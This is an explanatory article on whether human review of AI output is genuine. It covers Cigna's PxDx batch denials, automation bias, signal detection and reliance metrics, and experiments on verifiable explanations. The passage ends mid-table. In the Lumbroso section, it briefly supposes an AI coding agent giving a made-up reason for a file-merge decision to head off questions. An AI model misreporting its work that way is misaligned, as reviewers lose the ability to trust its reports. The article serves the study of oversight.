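# Human review of AI output: how presentation and ease of checking decide whether the review is genuine, and how to test it

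## What separates a genuine review from a formality?

Human review of AI output means that a person looks at what an AI system has produced, such as a diagnosis, code or a welfare decision, before it takes effect. Hospitals, insurers, public agencies and software companies use it as a safeguard, and some laws require it. It works only if the reviewer would notice a wrong output and stop it. Researchers have studied how people supervise automatic systems since at least the early 1980s, and they have found many ways that people with the power to reject an output can still let its errors through.

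### The Cigna claim denials

In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, denied certain claims. Cigna kept a list, called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), of the tests and treatments it accepted for each illness. Software marked a claim for denial if the test wasn't on the list for the patient's diagnosis. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the marked claims went to Cigna's medical directors. Former employees said these doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

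At that rate, doctors spent about 100 hours on all the claims. At one minute per claim, they would have spent 5,000 hours, the equivalent of about fourteen doctors working full time for the same two months. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. Before PxDx, Cigna had paid many of these small bills because reviewing them cost more than paying them.

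One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which only a test could have shown. An outside doctor then read the medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so the company would never hear about most mistakes. The records are evidence of how the doctors worked, but nobody has established how many of the 300,000 denials were mistakes. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that the system exists to speed up payment.

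Policyholders sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd had to assume their allegations were true and decide whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so by operating PxDx. Drozd held that the plan's wording rules out having an algorithm decide while a medical director merely "pushes the button". A California statute also reserves denials based on medical necessity for licensed professionals. On that point, he wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

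Cigna won other parts of the ruling. Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because, as Courthouse News reported, the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. He also found that three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx review. That fits Cigna's position from the start, reported in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, that only a small subset of services passes through the system. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied the 1.2-second allegation and that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

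The litigation has so far produced a reading of the plan, under which pressing the button does not count as making the decision, but no court has yet made a finding about what Cigna's doctors actually did. When the two sides filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and lawyers were still questioning witnesses. The parties proposed a timetable in which written argument over class certification (whether the case can cover all affected patients) would run until March 2027. A parallel suit in Connecticut, which Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023) tracks, shares many of the same witnesses.

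### A counterfactual test

PxDx is a lookup list, far simpler than a modern AI model, but the doctors' signatures raise the same problem as any approval of machine output. Their speed is only a symptom of that problem. On ProPublica's account, they would have signed the same denial whether the list was right or wrong about the patient. That suggests testing any review by asking whether the decision would have been different if the output had been wrong. In a *genuine review*, the outcome depends on whether the AI's output is right, because the reviewer examined evidence and could have rejected the output. *Rubber-stamping* is approving AI output without an examination that could have changed the decision.

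A review is genuine only if the reviewer is less likely to approve an output when it is wrong than when it is right, and only if examining the evidence causes that difference. Approval rates alone cannot show this. If an AI is right 99 times in 100, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of its outputs, and the rate for a reviewer who approves everything without checking is only one percentage point higher. Rejections prove little either, because a reviewer could reject one output in twenty at random to look diligent.

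A genuine review can also reach the wrong answer. The second Cigna doctor cited van Terheyden's records and may well have read them carefully. The reasoning was bad, but a different record could have changed the result.

Nobody can observe a counterfactual directly. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes a partial remedy: every consequential choice should come with the condition under which it would have gone otherwise, in a form that a third party can test. Suppose an AI coding agent reports that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. The report might be true, or it might just be a way to head off questions. If the agent adds that the older version still referred to a component that no longer exists, a reviewer can check. The agent may have made the reason up, but the check could then expose it. Without such a condition, Lumbroso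 argues, an outsider cannot tell the decision from a rubber stamp. The argument is conceptual, and the supporting episodes come mostly from Lumbroso's own projects, with no comparison group. Still, a written condition lets others investigate the counterfactual, which a signature alone does not. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, makes the related point that a recorded human acceptance does not by itself establish that the accepted work is correct.

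Muney's side can fairly reply that the medical judgement was made once, when the list was created, and that applying the list does not take a doctor. Tan argues more generally that a repeatable automatic check suits some parts of a workflow better than human judgement. But then the quality of the denials depends entirely on the list, so somebody has to test it. The doctor's signature adds no protection, and it gives the patient the impression that a physician considered the case.

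### Automation bias and reliance

Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial control. The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch report, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), quotes its central passage. Bainbridge observed that designers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure that it is working. The operator cannot follow the computer's calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A person who only watches the work also gets little practice at doing it.

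Psychologists later named one way that monitoring fails *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of searching for evidence oneself. TechDispatch cites Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) for the finding that people often follow a system's recommendation even when it conflicts with their training or with other information in front of them. Following a system that is usually right can be sensible, but when the recommendation replaces the search, people miss the exceptions that the search would have found.

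Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of *commission*, the person acts on wrong advice, as when a doctor orders a biopsy because the software marked a harmless shadow on a scan as a tumour. In an error of *omission*, the person misses something because the system did not flag it, as when a doctor overlooks a visible tumour that the software left unmarked. Omissions are easy to forget when designing a review, because many workflows send people only the flagged cases. Cigna said that PxDx automatically approves claims with the correct diagnosis codes. If doctors never see those claims, they cannot catch one that the system approved by mistake. Tan, summarising a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports that the bias affects novices and experts alike and that training alone does not prevent either kind of error.

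Reviewers should not simply trust AI less. *Overreliance* means accepting AI output that is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting output that is right. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting right output and rejecting wrong output, case by case, which a reviewer can't achieve just by changing their overall level of trust. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100. A reviewer who accepts everything lets ten errors through. A reviewer who becomes warier and rejects ten outputs, with no better idea of which ones are wrong, can expect to stop one error and throw out nine good answers. For the same reason, TechDispatch's standard for "meaningful" oversight, which requires human involvement to improve the quality of decisions, is harder to meet than the counterfactual test. A reviewer who responds to errors passes the counterfactual test but may still reject so many good outputs that the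 decisions get worse.

### Four conditions of a genuine review

A review's outcome can depend on whether the AI is right only if the reviewer has the knowledge to judge the output, access to independent evidence, enough time, and the authority to reject the output.

A reviewer without the relevant knowledge can judge only whether an output seems plausible, so they catch absurd outputs but miss believable mistakes. In the Basque Country, police officers and judges use a scoring tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. TechDispatch reports that many of them lacked the training to interpret the scores, and that some followed the tool's recommendations uncritically. General competence in the field was evidently not enough without an understanding of what the scores meant and when to doubt them.

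Evidence is independent when it does not come from the AI. A reviewer who sees only the output and the AI's own summary of it can check whether the two agree, but not whether either is correct. According to ProPublica, Cigna's medical directors lacked independent evidence; two former Cigna doctors said that the claims headed for denial arrived without even the patient's race and gender. The outside doctor who reversed van Terheyden's denial had the medical record. Lumbroso gives a present-day parallel in coding agents that ask a person to approve a command when that person has no realistic way to assess its consequences in the time available.

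How much time a review needs depends on the decision. TechDispatch compares checking that a photograph shows a person driving, which takes a glance, with judging whether the driver is breaking the law. So 1.2 seconds is too short to read a patient's file, but it may be enough for some other reviews. The reviewer needs enough time to establish whether the output is correct, which also takes effort and knowledge. With less time, even an able reviewer who has the file must rely on the recommendation. TechDispatch also cites Cummings (2017), on decision aids in aviation, for the view that time pressure can worsen automation bias, the tendency to defer to a system's recommendation.

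Reviewers may have formal authority to change a decision but be unable to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Client advisers had the formal right to change the category. According to TechDispatch, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above, and the advisers also had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to intervene. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Reviewers can also feel pressure to agree with a system because they would share the blame for its mistakes but have to explain their own.

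Sterz and colleagues (2024), whose framework TechDispatch adopts, say a reviewer needs a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to override, and "fitting intentions", meaning that the reviewer is actually trying to reduce the risk. The list above omits this last condition. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax data against what welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. TechDispatch describes staff who in theory had the power and understanding to override the notices, but whose targets rewarded the number they issued. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Reviewers who have the knowledge, evidence, time and authority for a genuine review must still want to carry it out, and an organisation that counts only volume gives them little reason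 to.

These cases come largely from journalism and investigations of failures, so they are good evidence of how review breaks down but poor evidence of how often it does. They also rarely isolate one cause. In Poland, for example, at least three of the four conditions failed together.

### Why the person, the AI and the interface belong in one evaluation

If an AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors, an error gets through in *e* × (1 − *c*) of all cases. With an AI that errs 5% of the time, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors reduces the rate to 1%, while one who catches 10% reduces it only to 4.5%. An organisation can measure *e* by testing the AI alone. The value of *c* depends as much on what the screen shows, how many cases are waiting and what kinds of mistake the AI makes as it does on the reviewer's ability. Cigna's ordinary process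 had a nurse screen a claim before a medical director reviewed it. If the same doctor is instead given a batch of fifty denials and a submit button, *c* can fall to nearly zero with no change in the doctor's skill.

A good machine and a good person do not reliably make a good team. TechDispatch cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers expected software to adjust the aircraft's stabiliser and pilots to deal with anything unusual. The pilots had too little training on the software and information about what it was doing. In emergencies they hesitated or struggled to override it, and two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Testing the software on its own, or the pilots in an aircraft without it, would not have covered the handover between them.

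Testing the parts separately also tends to misplace blame. Madeleine Elish, whom TechDispatch cites, calls the human operator in such arrangements a "moral crumple zone" because, like the part of a car that buckles in a collision, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver had been watching a television show. American accident investigators faulted the driver's inattention, but also found that Uber's system did too little to make sure the driver was paying attention, a problem that replacing the driver would not have fixed.

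## How can the quality of a review be measured?

An organisation that has people review AI output can get the approval rate from its own records. Finding the share of errors that reviewers catch takes much more work, so the approval rate is often the only number anyone has. But two reviewers can approve the same share of outputs even if one catches most of the errors and the other catches almost none.

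### Two reviewers who approve 95.1%

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and two reviewers each check all 1,000.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 50) | 30 | 4 |
| Right outputs rejected (of 950) | 19 | 45 |
| Approval rate | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| Hit rate (share of wrong outputs rejected) | 60% | 8% |
| False-alarm rate (share of right outputs rejected) | 2% | 4.7% |
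| Discrimination (d′) | 2.3 | 0.3 |

Reviewers A and B each reject 49 outputs. Most of A's rejections are correct, but B does little better than chance. B's rejections include four wrong outputs, and 49 outputs picked at random would include two or three. A misses 20 errors and B misses 46.

B's review may even do harm. If rejecting a right output is as bad as approving a wrong one, then approving everything would produce 50 mistakes, while A makes 39 and B makes 91. Even before counting B's pay, B's review is better than approving everything only if a missed error is more than about eleven times as bad as a wrongful rejection.

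Calculating the hit rate and the false-alarm rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong. An organisation can find out by having someone independently re-check a random sample, or by planting known errors. Re-checking only the rejected outputs is not enough, because all the missed errors are among the approved ones. Some judgments that people now hand to AI agents have no correct answer, so researchers have to measure deference in other ways.

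### Discrimination and the decision threshold

Psychologists developed signal detection theory for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. It separates two things that the hit rate combines. *Discrimination* is how well a reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones, regardless of any general tendency to approve or reject. The *decision threshold* is how much evidence of a fault the reviewer needs before rejecting an output. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI and must detect inaccurate and unfair outputs.

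The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer an impression of how faulty it looks. Wrong outputs look worse on average, but there is overlap, since some right answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. In the simplest version, the impressions from right outputs and from wrong outputs form two bell curves of equal width, and the reviewer rejects everything beyond a certain point. Discrimination, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

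d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For reviewer A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.02) is −2.05, which gives a d′ of 2.3. For reviewer B, the two values are −1.41 and −1.67, which gives a d′ of 0.3. A reviewer who can't tell correct outputs from incorrect ones at all has a d′ of zero, however many outputs they reject.

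Reviewer A could catch 45 of the 50 errors with the same d′ by rejecting outputs on weaker evidence, but would then also reject about 145 right outputs. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If both count equally, A has done worse, going from 39 mistakes to 150. If a missed error is twenty times as harmful as a wrongful rejection, the total harm falls from 419 units to 245. So when the catch rate rises, reviewers may have become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, or they may only be rejecting more readily.

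A test of reviewers has to include correct outputs and count how many of them people reject, because otherwise someone who rejects everything gets full marks. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which discusses tests of how well job candidates work with AI, recommends placing true but surprising statements next to the errors, so that a candidate can't score well just by objecting to whatever looks strange.

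Hit rates are hard to measure when a test contains few errors. If it contains three and the reviewer catches all of them, the hit rate is 100% and z is infinite. A common correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also uses, adds half a hit and one error to the count, so three out of three becomes 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%. This keeps z finite, but three errors still provide little information about the reviewer. Even with 50 errors, reviewer A's 60% is compatible with a long-run hit rate between about 46% and 72%. If the AI errs only once in a hundred outputs, collecting 50 errors takes about 5,000 reviewed outputs.

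### How a recommendation can move the threshold

An interface can change the threshold without changing accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words containing misleading cues and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group had no AI help. Three groups saw a yes-or-no recommendation that GPT-4 had generated in advance: one saw it alone, one with an explanation, and one with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 70%. Each person did ten practice rounds with feedback and ten test rounds without.

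In this experiment, a hit meant spotting a theme that was present. The threshold is therefore how much evidence people needed to accept a theme, not how much they needed to reject the AI's advice. Compared with no AI, all three designs with a recommendation lowered the threshold, by 0.19 to 0.34 standard deviations. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation did not change the threshold significantly. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups.

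An evaluation that reports only the percentage of correct answers can thus miss a change in the mix of mistakes. People who accept a theme on less evidence will miss fewer real themes and accept more false ones. Benk and Miller give the example of a forensic analyst searching a large set of files for suspects, for whom a lower threshold means more false accusations.

Whether the change was for the worse is less clear. The baseline threshold was 1.16, where zero is neutral, so people were very reluctant to accept a theme, and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. A lower threshold would be bad in a criminal investigation but might be good in cancer screening, where a miss can do more harm than a false alarm. The study also had only twenty rounds per person, so it could have failed to detect modest differences in discrimination. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible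 as novices, but they tested lay people. They base this conclusion on their finding that people who knew more about the task were better at it but did not have a different threshold.

### Judgments before and after the advice

A reviewer's final decisions do not reveal what the AI's advice changed. If a doctor and an AI both diagnose pneumonia and are both right, the doctor may have checked the X-ray carefully or simply agreed. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore record a judgment before the person sees the advice and another one after it. They then calculate two ratios:

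- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first judgments that people corrected when the AI gave right advice.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of right first judgments that people kept when the AI gave wrong advice.

Both ratios leave out cases where the AI agreed with the person's first judgment, because an unchanged answer there could come from either the person's own judgment or the AI's advice. A person who relied on the AI appropriately in every case would score 100% on both.

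Schemmer and colleagues tried this on 200 people recruited online, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it was right on exactly half. Among people who saw only the AI's verdict, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. These people therefore changed their minds about as often when the AI was wrong (28%) as when it was right (30%), and mostly kept their first answer in both cases. This undercuts the researchers' reading of the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. A second group also saw the words that had influenced the AI. They changed their minds 31% of the time when it was wrong and 39% when it was right, so the advice's correctness made somewhat more difference. Either ratio on its own can make people look better at judging advice than they are,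 since someone who never changes their mind has perfect self-reliance.

A larger body of data shows a similar pattern. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments on matters such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and misleading headlines. When the AI disagreed with someone's first judgment, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. They therefore responded to the quality of the advice, but weakly. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so they would also have done better to follow it more often.

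Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which nobody sees the AI's answer before judging. If the first person and the AI agree, their answer stands; if they disagree, a second person decides. This was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, though it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Its advantage came from cases in which the AI was right. The procedure has a serious drawback for reviews meant mainly to stop the AI's errors, because when the AI was wrong, the second person often made the same mistake, and people who had seen the AI's answer did better.

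The ratios require reviewers to make a first judgment before they see the AI's output, which limits where the ratios can be used. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 20 of the 22 experiments they examined had people decide both before and after the advice. In most workplace reviews, the reviewer sees the AI's output first. An organisation can add a first judgment to take the measurement, but it then measures a different review from the one it normally runs, because people who have committed to an answer may treat the AI's answer differently.

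Raees and Papangelis also found that researchers disagree about what counts as overreliance. Two studies that report it may therefore have measured different things. Suppose a person gives a wrong answer, the AI gives the same one, and the person keeps it. Some researchers count this as overreliance because the person accepted wrong output. Schemmer and colleagues don't, because the AI changed nothing. The first definition suits an organisation that wants to know how many errors get through, and the second suits one that wants to know whether the advice misleads its staff.

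### What a mistaken choice costs

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often a person follows the AI from how well the person chooses when to follow it. It expresses both in terms of payoff, meaning whatever a right decision is worth. This separation addresses a contradiction in how researchers interpret their results. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, researchers often conclude that people relied on it too little, but most of the individual mistakes may come from accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much.

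Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right in 60 of them. Always following the AI, the more accurate of the two, would give 60 right decisions. Someone who could always tell from the file which of them was right would make 100. The doctor follows the AI in 70 cases and is right in 48 of them. She overrules it in the other 30 and is right in 18, so she makes 66 right decisions in total.

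An ideal chooser who had to follow the AI exactly 70 times would get 90 right, because ten of those times the AI would be wrong. So of the 40 extra right decisions available, the doctor lost ten by following the AI too often, which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*. She lost another 24 by following it in the wrong cases, which they call *discrimination loss*, and gained the remaining six. Telling her to trust the AI less could recover ten decisions at most. To recover the other 24, she would need better ways of telling when the AI is wrong. (In real cases even an ideal chooser makes some mistakes, because the file does not settle every question.)

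Counting payoffs also gives each mistake its proper weight. If the doctor and the AI are equally likely to be right about a case, it makes no difference on average whose answer she picks. A simple count of overreliance would treat following the AI in that case the same as following it when it was very likely to be wrong.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and others had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even someone who chose perfectly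 when to follow it would have gained little over always following it. The participants did worse than if they had always followed the AI, so following it more often would have helped them.

The method's weak point is that researchers have to estimate how well an ideal chooser would perform. When every case is a different piece of text, the data do not show how often the AI would be right on similar cases. The main estimates in the reanalysis are based on an ideal chooser that knows each answer in advance, which makes human discrimination look worse than it is. Guo and colleagues also ran a more conservative version that groups similar cases, and reached the same conclusions.

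### Comparing the result with the AI alone and with people alone

A reviewed process needs comparing with what the AI achieves with no reviewer, and with the *unassisted baseline*, which is how well the same people do the same task without the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, give two examples from one set of experiments that used the same design:

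| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On hotel reviews, people made the AI's results worse. Comparing the combined result only with people working alone would have missed this, and would have made the AI seem more useful for hotel reviews (a gain of 14 points) than for birds (9 points). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task also know better when to overrule it. An organisation might still keep human reviewers for the hotel task for legal reasons or accountability, but it couldn't claim that they made the decisions more accurate.

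The two examples fit a broader pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. Results varied widely between experiments, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss against the better of the two disappeared among the studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have been a sign that the problem was going away.

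A newer synthesis suggests that it has not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and update the results as new experiments appear. By October 2026 the agents had included 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) and worse than the better of the two alone (by 0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. The agents may also have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand. Still, the 2024 analysis found the same pattern, although it shared almost no papers with this one and covered quite different kinds of AI.

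These averages cover writing and other creative work as well as decisions, so a hospital can't use them to judge whether its own review works. They also give every case the same weight, although review exists mainly for cases where the AI is wrong. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, looked at those cases separately. They reanalysed 65,840 answers from experiments by Bansal and others, in which people received an AI's answer and an explanation but couldn't ask it anything. On average, people with advice did better than both people alone and the AI alone, almost entirely because they accepted the AI's right answers. But on every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people without advice.

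People don't necessarily do worse when the AI is wrong. In a second dataset that Riedl and Weidmann analysed, 667 people could talk with a chatbot about problems in maths, physics and moral reasoning, and they improved even on questions that the chatbot could not solve alone. But they were working out answers with the AI, whereas a reviewer usually has to approve or reject a finished one. The chatbots, GPT-4o and the small model Llama-3.1-8B, were also much weaker than current ones.

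An organisation can apply the same method to its own review by reporting results separately for correct and incorrect AI outputs, each next to the unassisted baseline. If reviewers catch 40% of the AI's errors but would have got 70% of those cases right working alone, seeing the AI's answer is making them worse at the cases they are meant to catch. The organisation also has to repeat the measurement when it changes the model. Riedl and Weidmann found that people differed almost as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in how good their judgment was, so a reviewer who does well with an accurate model may do badly with a less accurate one.

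### Time, opened files, eye movements and trust

Measuring hits and false alarms takes effort, so organisations often look for signs that are easier to collect, most obviously the time per case. A very short time can rule out a genuine review, as with the 1.2 seconds per claim reported at Cigna, but a longer time does not show that the review is genuine. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation, with no significant difference in accuracy. Experienced reviewers may be fast for good reasons, and staff who know that their manager tracks their time can leave a case open while they do something else.

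Many systems also log which documents a reviewer opens. If the only evidence that could have exposed an error was in a file the reviewer never opened, the approval cannot have depended on that evidence. If the reviewer did open the file, the log is evidence only that the information was available, not that the reviewer noticed it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats the availability of relevant information and a person's ability to notice it as separate requirements.

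Eye tracking records where on the screen a reviewer looks, which is closer to what they noticed than time spent or files opened. It can show that someone went straight from the AI's recommendation to the approve button, or that they compared the recommendation with the scan. It cannot show what they concluded, since people can look at something and still miss or misunderstand it. A reviewer may also not need to look at a part of the screen they already know. Like the other two measures, eye movements are better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it was done well.

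Asking reviewers how much they trust the AI is easier still, and many experiments do so. But trust is an attitude, and people can follow advice they distrust or reject advice from a system they generally trust. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, the group that saw explanations accepted right corrections more often, 39% of the time against 30%. Yet the two groups reported nearly the same trust in the AI, 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale. Raees and Papangelis conclude from their review that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily reveal whether people rely on an AI appropriately. Eight of the 22 studies reported how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. Those figures don't necessarily reveal it either because, like the approval rates of reviewers A and B, they leave out whether the AI was right.

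## When can an expert check an AI's answer, and at what cost?

A hit rate shows how many errors reviewers catch, but not why they miss the rest. One common reason is a high *verification cost*, meaning the time, effort and knowledge a person needs to tell whether an output is correct. A pharmacist can confirm in seconds that an AI copied a dose correctly from a prescription, but confirming that the dose suits the patient may take the medical record, a reference book and years of training.

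### Explanations that let a person verify the answer

Designers have often tried to make review easier by having the AI explain its answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. An accurate account of how the AI reached its answer does not necessarily do that.

They illustrate the point with two tasks in which the AI explains its answer by highlighting text. In the first, someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights a passage from a trusted source that says so. Reading the passage is enough to check the answer. In the second, the AI has to say whether a film review is positive. The review opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. The AI wrongly answers "positive" and highlights the words that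 influenced it most. Those words can make the answer look reasonable, but a person can only check it by reading the whole review, which means doing the task without the AI's help.

The Einstein question resembles a class of problems in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check. Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. Finding a way through can mean trying many routes, but anyone can follow a highlighted route and see whether it crosses a wall. If it does, there may still be another way out, so the person checking still has to solve the maze.

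Whether an explanation is sufficient also depends on the question. If the AI has to name the nearest of three exits, a route to one exit shows that people can reach that exit, not that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest route to each exit would be enough. Even then, people would have to trust that the AI had not overlooked a shorter route.

For some tasks, no explanation can show whether the answer is correct. A defendant's file can't establish whether he will commit another crime, because that depends partly on future events. A reviewer can still look for obvious flaws in the explanation, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. But a wrong answer can come with a believable reason, and a reviewer who spots a bad reason may reject a correct answer.

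Fok and Weld compared their theory with the results of earlier experiments on 29 tasks. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five tasks, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened without explanations. The pattern fits the theory, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public. For example, two of the studies gave people written arguments about multiple-choice questions on long texts, and Fok and Weld counted only the interactive version, which was the successful one, as allowing verification. A better test would vary the effort needed for checking within one experiment.

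### Cheaper checks in a maze

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with 731 online workers in the United States. Each person saw mazes with four possible exits and had to find the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some people saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

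The first experiment, with 340 people, used mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. On the largest mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the exit. The difference was 1.74 on the scale of a statistical model, where zero means no difference, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) of 0.89 to 2.76. It was 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) for medium mazes and 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) for small ones. The highlighted route may also have helped on medium mazes, but this is uncertain because the interval includes zero.

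The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by replacing the highlighted route with written directions ("left, up, right"). These contain the same information, but people have to trace them through the maze step by step. People accepted more wrong suggestions with written directions than with highlights, and about as many as with no explanation. In a small exploratory experiment, the route changed colour where it crossed a wall. Fifteen people each saw three wrong suggestions in that version, and nobody accepted any of them.

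In an experiment with 114 people, overreliance was also lower when each correct maze earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last experiment, 76 people could give up part of a 100-credit reward to get an explanation. They gave up about 17 credits more for highlights on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people often decide not to check after weighing the effort against what they stand to gain, so overreliance is not an unavoidable bias.

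The mazes were an unusually favourable case because every wrong answer came with a visible fault. A real AI can give a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (Stanford HAI, 2023), Vasconcelos said that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than doing the task itself.

### Do hard tasks make explanations more useful or less?

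A later experiment, reported in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), seems to show the opposite. It asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or professor. Everyone saw an AI's answer, and 97 of them also saw which words had influenced it most. The analysis covered 14 biographies that the AI had got wrong. Each participant saw five of these with the AI's answer, mixed with 14 that it had got right.

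Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they classified the same biographies without the AI. A score of 0 means everyone chose the same profession, and 1 means the answers were spread evenly over all five professions. On the easiest biographies, the odds of accepting the AI's wrong answer were about three times as high without explanations as with them. This difference shrank as difficulty rose and, according to the fitted model, disappeared at a score of about 0.5. On the hardest biographies, people with explanations accepted slightly more wrong answers than people without them.

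So explanations reduced overreliance for hard mazes in one study and for easy biographies in the other. "Hard" means different things in the two studies. A large maze takes more effort than a small one, but it still has one clear solution, and the highlighted route lets people check it quickly. An ambiguous biography takes no longer to read than a clear one, but it is hard because two professions seem plausible, and highlighting a few words does not show which is right.

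| Task and explanation | Finding the answer alone | Checking with the explanation | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, highlighted route | Quick | Quick | No clear change |
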